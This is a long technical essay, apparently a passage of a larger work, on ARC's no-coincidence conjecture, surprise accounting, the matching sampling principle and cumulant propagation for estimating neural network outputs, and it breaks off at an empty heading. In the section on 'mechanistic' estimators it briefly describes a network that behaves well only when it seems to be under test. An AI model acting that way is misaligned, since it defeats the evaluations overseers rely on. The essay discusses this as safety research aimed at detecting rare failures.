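Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for random networks that could replace the circuits. Such a network has to give nearly unrelated outputs for different inputs. Otherwise, a pattern that looks outrageous may be ordinary for networks of its kind.

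The answer depends on the activation function σ, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its sum. Dunbar and Aaronson follow two inputs through the layers of a very wide network and track the correlation between the values they produce. Two inputs that are uncorrelated at one layer have, at the next, a correlation of

$$\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]},$$

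where z follows the standard normal distribution. If the average of σ(z) isn't zero, every input gets the same push in the same direction, and different inputs start to look alike. For ReLU, the common function that replaces negative values with zero, the correlation goes from 0 to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it keeps climbing toward 1. Subtracting about 0.40 from every ReLU output brings the average to zero, and the correlation then fades exponentially with depth. The function tanh, which is symmetric around zero, needs no adjustment. GeLU, a smoothed relative of ReLU, does.

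A deep random ReLU network therefore gives almost the same output for every input. If that output were always positive, nobody would need to explain why. Whether a behavior counts as a coincidence depends on what typical networks do, and a constant as small as 0.40 can change what they do.

The paper states that its result relies on an approximation for wide networks, and that for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with depth. Even then, the remaining dependence between outputs is only polynomially small, not exponentially small as it is for reversible circuits.

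Dunbar and Aaronson then propose a network version of the conjecture and take no position on whether it is true. Each network uses tanh, takes n numbers that are each +1 or −1, and returns n numbers. The property that is supposed to be rare is that no input makes every output negative. I think this property isn't rare as they state it. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of an all-negative output, so a network that behaves like a random function has the property about 37% of the time. No verifier can accept all of those networks and still reject 99% of random networks. This would be fixed if the property covered only half of the outputs, just as it covers only a third of the bits in ARC's circuit version.

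### Is the record of explained coincidences a fair sample?

Little is settled about the formal conjecture, so the case for the principle comes mostly from experience. *Returning to ARC* describes two bets behind ARC's plan, the first being that all computational phenomena have good explanations. Christiano calls this bet philosophically bold and very likely correct. His examples include simulated billiard balls that drift toward one side of the table and a search program that solves 99% of its puzzles when analysis predicted 1%. He writes that in essentially every such case, people eventually understood the process well enough to roughly predict the results. Physicists may have no name for the principle, but they follow it when they keep assigning graduate students to an anomaly until it is understood.

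This record would be much the same even if some coincidences had no explanation. Such a coincidence would look exactly like one whose explanation nobody has found yet, so mathematicians would list it as an open problem and never count it against the principle. They also prefer to work on questions that seem likely to have satisfying answers.

Gowers limits the principle to natural statements, and he judges how natural a statement is partly by how few arbitrary constants it needs. A trained network consists almost entirely of arbitrary constants, so ARC is extending the principle well beyond the statements he applies it to.

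A commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle* made a related objection. Kurt Gödel showed that some short true statements have only extremely long proofs, and Stephen Wolfram has argued that the behavior of many simple programs has no explanation shorter than the computation itself. ARC replies that a reason needn't be a proof, and that it doesn't expect a reason for every fact. Hilton would decide which facts need one by counting rather than by mathematical taste. If it takes 10 bits to pick out one case, there are about 1,000 cases to choose from, and an event with a 1% chance should occur in about ten of them, so those ten need no explanation. An event needs a reason only when it is much too unlikely for the number of cases to account for it. By this standard the near-integer above does need one, because picking out 163 from the numbers below 1,000 takes only 10 bits, while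 a one-in-a-trillion chance corresponds to about 40.

Hilton's rule also applies to a network. Weights that occupy a million bits could be chosen to match about a million coin flips, and that choice would fully explain the match. If the same weights matched ten million flips, the choice could not explain it. The rule seems to me the best answer to the worry about naturalness, because it counts the bits in a network's arbitrary constants instead of excluding the network for having them. It doesn't show that an explanation always exists.

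David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, finds the principle dubious but not absurd, and he is bothered by the case of Hadamard matrices. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe that one exists for every size that is a multiple of 4, but under the presumption of independence we would expect none of size 668. Two random rows of that length agree in exactly half their places about 3% of the time, and the table has 222,778 pairs of rows. Even with 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ possible tables, the expected number of Hadamard matrices is around 2⁻⁶⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰. Matolcsi and his colleagues looked for a simple reason why the matrices should always exist and found none. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation everyone has missed.

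The case has become more awkward since he wrote. *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, working with colleagues and the AI model Claude, has announced a matrix of size 668 and others that fill every gap up to 2,000. Symmetry in a particular matrix can explain why that matrix works, but not why there should be one for every multiple of 4. Each new size also makes it a little harder to suppose that the conjecture is false.

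### How long may an explanation be?

A reason can exist and still be too long to use, but the length of a proof is a poor guide to the length of the reason. The Riemann hypothesis, about the zeros of a function that governs how the primes are distributed, has a one-sentence heuristic justification: the primes behave as a natural random model predicts. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that the AI proof of November 2026 runs to 17 million lines of computer-checked code and that an attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. A shorter proof may follow, since Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that same month that a human proof was emerging. Either way, the example supports ARC's view that reasons can be far shorter than proofs, at least for a statement that mathematicians find natural.

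For circuits, the conjecture requires only that an explanation's length be polynomial in the circuit's size. An explanation of a trillion-parameter network could therefore contain a trillion trillion numbers, the square of the network's size, and still qualify. ARC thinks a length nearly proportional to the circuit's size is probably enough, but this is a further guess. ARC also concedes that some V might satisfy the conjecture with strings that can't naturally be read as descriptions of structure.

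Even a short explanation may be too hard to find. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that no fast algorithm could learn anything from its code beyond how it responds to inputs. The original program would still be a good explanation of the scrambled one, but nobody could recover it. The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid this problem by watching a network during training and recording structure as it forms. This leads to Christiano's second and riskier bet, that finding explanations takes a feasible amount of computation.

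## How can one tell a good explanation from a bad one?

A computer searching for explanations needs a score to compare candidates. ARC began with proof as its standard, then tried counting bits of surprise, and since 2025 has mostly asked whether an explanation lets an estimator do as well as sampling. ARC made each change because of problems with the previous standard.

### Proofs about a network that picks the largest number

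Someone who understands why a network is accurate should be able to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. A better understanding should allow a shorter proof and a bound closer to the true accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, with funding from ARC.

The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. On average, the networks got 99.92% of all possible inputs right. They use a simple method. A step called attention sets how much weight each number in the input gets, and a number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller. The network then copies the number with the most weight to its output.

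Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument shows that a certain program never overestimates a network's accuracy, whatever the weights, and the calculation is a record of running that program on one particular network. Nearly all of the length is in the record, so the researchers measured length by counting arithmetic operations. They tried 102 strategies, including these:

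| Proof strategy | Operations (about) | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the attention mechanism to skip more cases | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

At the far end is a proof of no length at all, which guarantees an accuracy of at least 0%.

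Knowing how the network's parts fit together makes the proof four million times shorter and weakens the bound by less than five percentage points. The bound also reflects the quality of the explanation. Some of the short proofs assume that attention depends on a single direction in the data, and among these, the bound tended to be tighter for networks in which the assumption was closer to true. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) later used short proofs to compare rival accounts of networks trained on a problem in abstract algebra, and its own account gave tighter bounds from shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) values the method because it favors explanations that are both accurate and simple.

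But the guarantee weakens as the proofs get shorter, even for a network with one layer and about 8,300 weights. The table of attention scores comes from multiplying several matrices together. Its main component is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so dropping everything else does almost no harm. But multiplying the matrices takes many operations, so a shorter proof has to simplify each matrix separately, which introduces a small error each time. The proof must then allow for the worst way the errors could combine, and this allowance is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof no longer guarantees anything useful.

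For example, ten thousand errors of +1 or −1 with random signs typically add up to about 100 in either direction. A proof that contains no information about the signs has to allow for a total of 10,000. In a deep network, this gap can grow further at every layer.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the paper, concludes that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable because it is hard to prove a lack of structure. In one of its examples, an early unit in an image network detects curves and feeds a later unit. A researcher who sees this connection can reasonably say that the later unit detects curves too, but to prove it they would have to show that no other unit cancels the signal, even though there is no reason to think one does.

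The experiment supports this diagnosis only in part. Some of the looseness came from things the researchers hadn't worked out, such as how the network copies numbers so compactly, and a better explanation might remove that part. The main obstacle is the errors with no pattern, since there may be nothing about them to explain. Much like ARC, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with a heuristic estimate of the typical case.

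### An estimate in place of a guarantee

Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, did this for a similar network that reads ten different numbers. It has about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs, far too many for the brute-force proof. Wu estimated the average probability that the network gives to the right answer. For each possible largest number, his method tracks how attention is divided between that number and the others, and then how this affects the output. It summarizes each distribution by the average of each tenth. When it has to combine quantities whose relationship is unknown, it treats them as independent, so that errors mostly cancel.

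The estimated accuracy was 0.99992 and the true accuracy was 0.99990. But for a network this accurate, a guess of 1 would also have been close. Wu ran a better test by adding random noise to all the weights to make 100 copies with a wide range of accuracies. The estimates for these copies were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average, which is decent for a calculation that takes three seconds.

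A heuristic estimate is harder to judge than a proof. A proven lower bound can't exceed the true value, so of two proofs of equal length, the one with the higher bound is better. But an estimate can match the true value by luck, or because its inventor kept adjusting the method until it did. Wu points out that he had few things to adjust and didn't use the results to choose among them. A general standard would need to penalize such adjustments.

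### Counting surprise in bits

ARC's charge is a number of bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. The score of an explanation is

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise within the explanation}+\text{surprise that remains given the explanation}.$$

A better explanation has a lower total of two kinds of surprise. The surprise within an explanation measures how often something in it just happened to work out, or equivalently how many free choices went into it. The surprise that remains measures how unlikely the behavior still is for someone who knows only the explanation. They correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but can be added together because both are measured in bits.

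ARC demonstrates the method on a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The circuit has two halves of seven gates each. Both halves read the same inputs, and a final gate joins them. The wiring looks random, yet the output is TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| Explanation | Surprise within it | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
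| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is treated as a coin flip that came up TRUE, for a total of 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND adds 1 bit to the explanation. But an OR of two unrelated signals is TRUE three quarters of the time, so the surprise of each output falls from 1 bit to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

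The NOT gates take more work. At the first layer, exactly one wire in each matching pair from the two halves has a NOT. At all later layers, the two halves have NOTs in the same places. Checking this pattern for 15 pairs of wires takes 15 bits. Because of this pattern, the halves start with exactly opposite signals. If the AND and OR gates are random, the correlation between the two signals shrinks by half at each layer, from −1 to −1/2, −1/4 and finally −1/8. The chance that both signals are FALSE at the last gate drops from 1/4 to 7/32, so the output is TRUE with probability 25/32. This saves 15.08 bits, barely more than the 15 that checking took.

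The pattern helps only in combination with the next one, which is that wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Checking this takes another 7 bits. By a standard rule of logic, one half is then the exact negation of the other. A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains.

ARC knew that there probably wasn't a still better explanation, because it had built the circuit. It chose one half at random, negated a copy and joined the two with an OR, which fixed 23 yes-or-no choices that would otherwise have been free. The total surprise is also 23 bits. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, uses this comparison to define a full understanding of a network as an estimate with no more bits of total surprise than the bits of optimization that went into selecting the network. ARC thinks it has met this standard only for trained networks with a few dozen weights at most.

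Under this definition, if a network has memorized a list of unrelated facts, the list can be a full explanation, since nothing shorter exists. An argument that gives a very accurate estimate can still fail the definition by being too long. Wu's network has about 8,500 weights, and he limits the explanation's length to roughly one bit per weight, or less if the behavior doesn't depend on their exact values. He strongly suspects that his argument exceeds this limit.

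A good explanation can also cover cases beyond the evidence it was based on. Suppose someone had tested the circuit and knew only that it returned TRUE on at least 99% of inputs. The 23-bit explanation would probably still have the lowest total, and it implies that the circuit returns TRUE on the remaining inputs too. ARC wants explanations that extend in this way to rare events, where the dangerous exception is harder to measure than the common behavior.

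The weak point is that the number of bits assigned to an observation depends on the list of alternatives. Noting that a gate is an OR takes 1 bit only if AND and OR are the sole options and equally likely. If the gate could have been any of the 16 possible gates with two inputs, it would take 4 bits. One can just choose a list for a toy circuit, but nobody knows which list is the natural one for a trained network, and the bits of optimization are also hard to count.

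In 2024, ARC planned to have a computer adjust an explanation during training to minimize its total surprise. By 2026, ARC still defined full understanding in terms of surprise, but for practical purposes it measured an estimate's squared error for a given amount of computation. This measure is easier to work with and closer to what ARC needs for rare events.

### The matching sampling principle

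ARC's conjecture is that a good enough explanation always lets an estimator keep up with sampling. *Competing with sampling*, where the Alignment Research Center set out this matching sampling principle (MSP), starts with a simple version that has a hole in it. Let M be a network's architecture and θ its weights, and let M_θ(x) be its output on an input x of n random bits. The estimator G_M receives the weights, an explanation π and a tolerance ε. The conjecture says that every architecture has an estimator, and every choice of weights has an explanation at most a constant factor longer than the weights, for which the following holds at every ε > 0:

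$$\begin{aligned}&\text{running time of } G_M \;\le\; O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)\right),\\ &\Big(G_M(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\Big)^2\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)],\end{aligned}$$

and G_M is mechanistic.

The two bounds match the running time and error of sampling with 1/ε² runs of the network. At ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator can take about as long as 10,000 runs, and its squared error must be at most a ten-thousandth of the variance.

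An estimator can meet both bounds perfectly without explaining anything, because π can contain the answer. The average output is one number, so it easily fits in π, and G_M can copy it from there.

ARC closes the hole by asking many questions instead of one. The network now takes a second input c, the context, and the estimator has to give the average output for a context drawn at random after π is fixed:

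$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions. An explanation of a trillion-weight network has room for something like a trillion numbers, so it can't list the answers. It has to contain something from which the estimator can work out the answer to a question nobody has asked yet. (An architecture that ignores c still permits the old trick, but the conjecture covers all architectures, including those where the trick fails.)

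The error bound holds only on average over contexts c because it can't be met for some of them. For example, a network might treat c as a computer program and run it, and no explanation written in advance could describe the structure of every program.

M can also be a universal computer that reads θ as a program and runs it for at most a million steps. An estimator that worked for this M would work for every architecture, since any network is a program. If instead θ is empty and c is the program, there is nothing for π to explain in advance. The conjecture then says that one algorithm, given more time, gets closer and closer to the average output of every such program. The algorithm would have to discover the structure by itself, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes that the conjecture is arguably a bold claim. ARC has tested the version in which θ is empty and c is a network's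 random weights.

This leaves open how to find π for a trained network. A further version, which ARC calls "train and explain", adds a training algorithm T and an explaining algorithm E. Both receive the same random seed s, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. T returns the trained weights and E returns the explanation, and E may take at most a constant factor longer than T. The error bound is the same, except that T(s) replaces θ, E(s) replaces π, and both sides are averaged over random seeds as well as random contexts.

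Because E has the seed, it can follow every step of training and record structure as it appears. If explaining takes as much compute as training, the total doubles, which ARC considers a small increase if it avoids a catastrophe. The previous version is the special case in which neither algorithm has a time limit, so T can choose the weights that are hardest to explain and E can choose the most helpful explanation.

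Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (May 2026) make a broader claim in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it is given the training history or whatever other process selected the weights, and they call this conjecture bold. If it is true, someone could, for instance, estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules and from the strengths and weaknesses of the networks' strategies.

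For more sophisticated sampling methods, the wider claim nearly follows from the narrower one. Any unbiased sampling method can be treated as a new network whose input is the method's random bits and whose average output is the number we want. The MSP with ε = 1 then implies that there is a mechanistic estimate that takes about as long as one run of the method and has no more squared error. This argument is incomplete because the conjecture allows a different estimator for each architecture, and here the sampling method is part of the architecture.

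### What "mechanistic" means

Sampling meets the time and error bounds, at least on average, so the conjecture adds only the requirement that the estimator be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and explains it mostly through examples.

Suppose an explanation π suggests that a network's average output is 0 and is otherwise uninformative. An estimator runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. The Alignment Research Center says that a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 for n = 20, because nothing in π connects those 100 inputs to the others, whose estimated outputs stay at the default of 0.

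This seems counterintuitive, especially if the network does return 1 on every input. ARC argues that such a regularity must have a short explanation, and that the estimator should output 1 only when given that explanation. A network that behaves well only when it seems to be under test would produce the same hundred good results, and an estimator that generalized from them would wrongly predict good behavior on other inputs.

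In another example stubbornness gives the better answer. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if the whole number i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, so λ(12) = −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. What is its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion? Suppose we compute λ for m = 1,000 of them and the values add up to 40. The two estimates are

$$\text{sampling: }\frac{40}{1{,}000}=0.04,\qquad\text{mechanistic: }\frac{40}{2^{30}}\approx 0.00000004.$$

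The two estimates differ only in what they divide by. The mechanistic estimate assumes that λ is +1 half of the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated, so knowing 1,000 values doesn't change the estimate of zero for each of the others. If λ behaves like a series of coin flips, the true average is around 0.00003 in size, and the mechanistic estimate is off by about that much. The typical error from 1,000 samples is 0.03, a thousand times larger.

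Mathematicians have proved that λ is +1 half of the time. When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the example in 2026, nobody had proved the assumption that its values are unrelated, although the post noted that this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The AI proof of that hypothesis in November 2026, which Romero describes, implies that the values cancel in the sum almost as well as coin flips would, which is enough for the estimate. But an estimator can be mechanistic whether or not anyone has proved its assumptions. This one would be just as mechanistic if λ contained a hidden pattern that made the estimate badly wrong. ARC would then look for an argument to correct it.

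The estimator may choose the 1,000 numbers at random, as long as it doesn't assume that the rest resemble them. ARC applies the same rule to everything inside a network. If two units rise and fall together on 100 inputs, a mechanistic estimator is not allowed to conclude that they do so in general, even if the inputs came from a mechanistic model of an earlier layer.

The conjecture is hard to refute without a definition of "mechanistic", because a refutation would have to rule out every mechanistic estimator, and nobody can say exactly which estimators those are. A general proof faces the same problem. The published summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) says that the MSP might provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks. But the MSP can't provide that definition while its own statement depends on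 the undefined word "mechanistic".

This is less of a problem for results about particular networks. Anyone can compare an algorithm's error and computation with those of sampling, and people will probably agree that an algorithm is mechanistic if it only passes averages and correlations from layer to layer. ARC says its opinions on what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide its research, and so far its algorithms have been clear cases. Trained networks will be harder to judge, because π comes from a process that used data from running the network, and a table of measured averages could pass for a description of structure.

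### Explanations that nobody can check

A proof convinces anyone who checks it, wherever it came from. The MSP requires much less, because G_M doesn't have to verify that π is true.

ARC accepts this for two reasons. First, under the "train and explain" version, estimates should already be accurate on average over training runs, whether or not the estimator can check the explanations it reads. Second, some true explanations can't be checked in any reasonable time. Suppose a training algorithm tries a huge number of random sets of weights and keeps the set whose average output is furthest from what its structure would suggest. No structure in those weights accounts for their behavior, which is a fluke that the search selected for. The explaining algorithm has access to the search and can report that the weights are an unusually extreme case, but it can't prove this briefly, so the estimator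 has to rely on the report without checking it.

A version with checkable explanations is possible if the estimator's time is multiplied by about the number of bits in the weights. To see why, suppose each set of weights gives a different random function, and k bits of weights allow 2ᵏ of them. Picking the most extreme one multiplies the typical squared deviation by roughly k. Sampling then beats the default estimate once there is time to run about one k-th of the inputs, and with k times as much time the estimator could run every input. For a trillion-weight network, this would multiply the computation by at least a trillion, and ARC doesn't expect anyone to have that much computing power.

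So instead of trusting the argument itself, as with a proof, one has to trust the procedure that produced it. This is reasonable when developers run the explaining algorithm themselves and know that it works, but it gives little assurance to an outsider who receives only a network and its explanation. And since the guarantee is an average over training runs, the explanation could still be badly wrong in a rare run.

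### From matching sampling to beating it

The Alignment Research Center uses an imagined circuit to show why one might expect reasoning from structure to keep up with sampling. The circuit has 100 input bits, and the default estimate of its average output is 0.5, while the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference. If the gap is too large to be chance, something must explain it. For example, several gates may share inputs, in which case π can include this fact and the estimator can use it to correct its answer without running the circuit.

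Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. There is no reason for the 49%, so π says only that the other 90 bits are irrelevant. The estimator then goes through the combinations one at a time. If it has time for only 512, it counts those and assumes that half of the others give 1. The typical errors are

$$\text{mechanistic: }\frac{\sqrt{512\times 0.25}}{1{,}024}\approx 0.011,\qquad \text{sampling: }\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{512}}\approx 0.022.$$

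The mechanistic estimator's relative advantage is smallest at this budget. With 1,024 runs, the estimator's answer is exact, while sampling is still off by about 0.016. Examples like this are why ARC claims only to match sampling in general. When the remaining work is checking many unrelated cases, a clever method helps by a modest factor at best.

Training fills networks with structure that an estimator could exploit. ARC therefore expects an estimator that can match sampling on every network, including those with almost no structure, to do far better than sampling on trained ones. It has in mind gains like the one for the detector with three independent conditions, where three million runs replaced 10¹⁸. Its expectation is plausible, but the MSP doesn't imply it, because an estimator that only matched sampling on every trained network would still satisfy the conjecture.

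Merely matching the accuracy of sampling is not useful for rare events. If a network does something dangerous on one input in a billion, an estimator given as much time as a million runs of the network could always answer zero and still be well within the MSP's error limit. Even with a complete proof of the MSP, ARC would need a separate reason to believe that its estimators do much better than guaranteed on the networks people actually train.

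## Can it beat sampling on random networks?

The best evidence for the matching sampling principle comes from untrained networks. In May 2026, Wilson Wu and others at ARC showed how to estimate the average output of a network with random weights without running it. For wide networks with few layers, their method reaches a given accuracy with far less arithmetic than sampling. Random weights contain no structure for an explanation to describe, so π is empty here and the estimator has only the weights to work from.

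### Half-spaces first

ARC began with an easier problem, which was to find the fraction of all directions in n dimensions that lie inside every one of k random half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which here passes through the origin. This fraction is also the chance that k units in a single random layer are all active at once. Each half-space contains half of the directions, so the presumption of independence gives 2⁻ᵏ. The true fraction depends on how the half-spaces overlap. In a plane, for example, two half-planes that face 60° apart share a third of all directions, while the presumption of independence gives a quarter.

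The Alignment Research Center treats the problem as a product of k functions, each equal to 1 inside its half-space and 0 outside. The algorithm multiplies in one function at a time. After each multiplication, it replaces the result with the closest polynomial of low degree to keep the expression from growing too large. At the end, it computes the average of the last polynomial exactly. Gabriel Wu used the same alternation of deduction and projection. To compete with 1/ε² samples, the degree has to be the largest whole number d with nᵈ ≤ 1/ε². In 100 dimensions, cubic polynomials are therefore enough to compete with a million samples.

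The method matches or beats sampling on half-spaces, up to logarithmic factors. The Alignment Research Center is further behind with a related method for the permanents of random tables of 0s and 1s. It also had no general solution for half-spaces drawn from a lopsided distribution or chosen by a learning algorithm.

### The network and the question

The networks in the May 2026 paper are multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. With L hidden layers and n units in each layer, the output is

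$$M_\theta(x)=W^{(L+1)}\,\phi\Big(W^{(L)}\cdots\phi\big(W^{(1)}x\big)\cdots\Big).$$

Each W is an n-by-n table of weights, θ stands for all the weights, and φ is the activation function, usually ReLU. The input x consists of n independent standard normal numbers. Every weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, which keeps the typical size of the outputs about the same at any width.

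The estimator receives a particular set of weights and must estimate the network's average output over all inputs. Averaging over the weights instead, as much of the theory of wide networks does, would make the question trivial. The last layer's weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the average over all networks is zero. Wu and colleagues average over networks only when they score the errors.

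### Cumulants

Cumulant propagation passes a summary of the activations from layer to layer. The summary is a list of cumulants, statistics that describe how groups of quantities vary together. A first-order cumulant κ(X) is an average, and a second-order cumulant κ(X, Y) is a covariance, or a variance when X and Y are the same quantity. One formula defines the cumulants of every order:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_1\cdots X_k]=\sum_{P}\;\prod_{S\in P}\kappa\big(X_s: s\in S\big),$$

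where P runs over all the ways to divide the k quantities into groups. For two quantities this is the familiar 𝔼[XY] = 𝔼[X]𝔼[Y] + Cov(X, Y). For three quantities whose averages are zero, it reduces to κ(X, Y, Z) = 𝔼[XYZ].

Third-order cumulants can detect relations that covariances miss. Let X and Y be independent coin flips, each +1 or −1, and let Z be their product. Any two of the three are independent, so all the covariances are zero. But XYZ always equals 1, so κ(X, Y, Z) = 1.

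For a normal distribution, every cumulant of order three or higher is zero, so a list of cumulants describes a normal distribution plus a series of corrections. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some maximum order K and applies the presumption of independence by treating the rest as zero, apart from an exception described below. It can't track many orders because the number of cumulants grows too quickly. A layer of 256 units has 256 averages, about 33,000 distinct variances and covariances, 2.8 million distinct third-order cumulants and 183 million fourth-order ones.

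For a wide random network, the estimate needs only the low-order cumulants. Each unit receives a weighted sum of many activations, and by the central limit theorem these sums are close to normal. The covariance between two different units has a typical squared size of about 1/n, a third-order cumulant of three different units has one of about 1/n², and so on. Stopping at order K leaves out terms with a squared size of about 1/nᴷ, so the squared error of the estimate should also be about 1/nᴷ.

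### Through the network, one layer at a time

The input is easy. Its averages are 0, its variances are 1, and all its other cumulants are 0.

Multiplying by a table of weights W is also straightforward. The averages μ become Wμ, the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ, and in general cumulants of order r are multiplied by r copies of W. This step introduces no error of its own, but it takes a lot of computation, around nʳ⁺¹ operations for cumulants of order r.

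The activation function causes the trouble, because applying ReLU to a normal distribution produces something that isn't normal. Here the algorithm uses a Hermite expansion, which writes a function as a sum of Hermite polynomials. The first few are 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. When z is standard normal, the product of any two different Hermite polynomials averages zero. Cutting the sum short therefore gives the best approximation of that degree, by average squared error. For ReLU the expansion begins

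$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\approx 0.399+0.5\,z+0.199\,(z^2-1)-0.017\,(z^4-6z^2+3)+\cdots$$

The algorithm makes a separate expansion for each unit, based on that unit's own average and variance. The coefficients then determine how the activation function changes the cumulants. Suppose two units receive jointly normal inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance c. Their outputs have covariance

$$0.25\,c+0.0796\,c^2+0.0066\,c^4+\cdots$$

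A longer formula of the same kind covers the higher orders, summing one term for each way of linking the units through the cumulants of their inputs. The algorithm keeps only the terms that matter most in a wide network.

These steps repeat until the last layer, where the algorithm returns the estimated averages. With one hidden layer the answer is exact, because the inputs to that layer really are normal. Errors build up from the second hidden layer on.

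### When the same unit appears twice

The algorithm described so far doesn't work because it underestimates the variance of each unit's output. At width 256, the correlation c between the inputs to two different units is typically about 1/16. At that value, the first term of the series gives 98% of the covariance, and it would give even more in a wider network. But the variance of a unit's output is its covariance with itself, so c = 1. The first term is then 0.25, while the true variance is 0.341, so more than a quarter of the variance is missing however wide the network is.

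The first correction avoids the series wherever a unit is repeated. The variance of φ(z) is the average of its square minus the square of its average, and both averages involve only one variable. For ReLU this gives exactly 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. More generally, if a unit appears several times in a cumulant, the algorithm rewrites the cumulant using powers of that unit's output, so that each unit appears only once, and then takes Hermite expansions of the powers. Wu and colleagues call the cumulants of these powers "power cumulants".

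The second correction applies when K is odd. In that case, the cumulants of order K + 1 in which every unit appears an even number of times are too large to ignore. For K = 1, these are the variances. In the first hidden layer, a unit's input has mean 0 and a variance of about 2, so its ReLU output averages about 0.56. An algorithm that tracked only averages and assumed a variance of 1 would estimate 0.40. The corrected algorithm tracks one extra number, the sum of the large cumulants. For K = 1, this is the layer's total variance, which the random weights spread almost evenly among the next layer's units.

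Wu and colleagues tested whether the corrections mattered by removing both. Without them, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, and at width 256 the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling. ARC had described cumulant propagation in 2022 without these corrections, and says it found them only because it had made beating sampling its goal. This counts in favor of the new standard, despite its problem with the word "mechanistic".

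The general idea is older than ARC. Wu and colleagues trace it at least to a 1999 paper by Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton, which gave formulas for the mean and variance of a unit's output when its input is normally distributed. Other researchers later added covariances. The new paper extends the method to cumulants of any order and analyzes the error.

### The two theorems

For the proofs, Wu and colleagues fix the number of hidden layers L, assume that the activation functions are polynomials, and let the width n grow. The tolerance ε may depend on n, as long as it stays between 0 and 1 and shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The first theorem says that there is an estimator G for which every output i satisfies

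$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\big(G(\theta,\varepsilon)_i-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)_i]\big)^2\Big]=O(\varepsilon^2)\quad\text{in time}\quad O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

Sampling reaches the same error in the same running time, because it takes 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each. So the first theorem shows that cumulant propagation matches sampling, up to a constant factor.

The second theorem shows that the running time drops to O(n/ε²), a factor of n less than sampling, if ε² is at most a constant times 1/n². The saving comes from storing the highest-order cumulants in factorized form, as combinations of smaller tables. From the third order on, this takes about nᴷ⁻¹ numbers instead of nᴷ and gives exactly the same estimate. For a network of width 1,000, the condition requires a squared error of roughly one in a million or less. Sampling would need about a million runs to reach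 that accuracy.

In both theorems, K is the smallest whole number for which 1/nᴷ is at most ε². The proof goes through the network layer by layer. It first bounds the size of the true cumulants and then shows that the terms the algorithm drops are small enough.

The guarantee is an average over random weights, so the estimate for a particular network could be much worse. The constants in the O notation depend on depth, and the theorems don't specify the width at which the advantage begins. They also don't cover ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, although Wu and colleagues believe more work would extend the proofs to it.

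### How much it saves in practice

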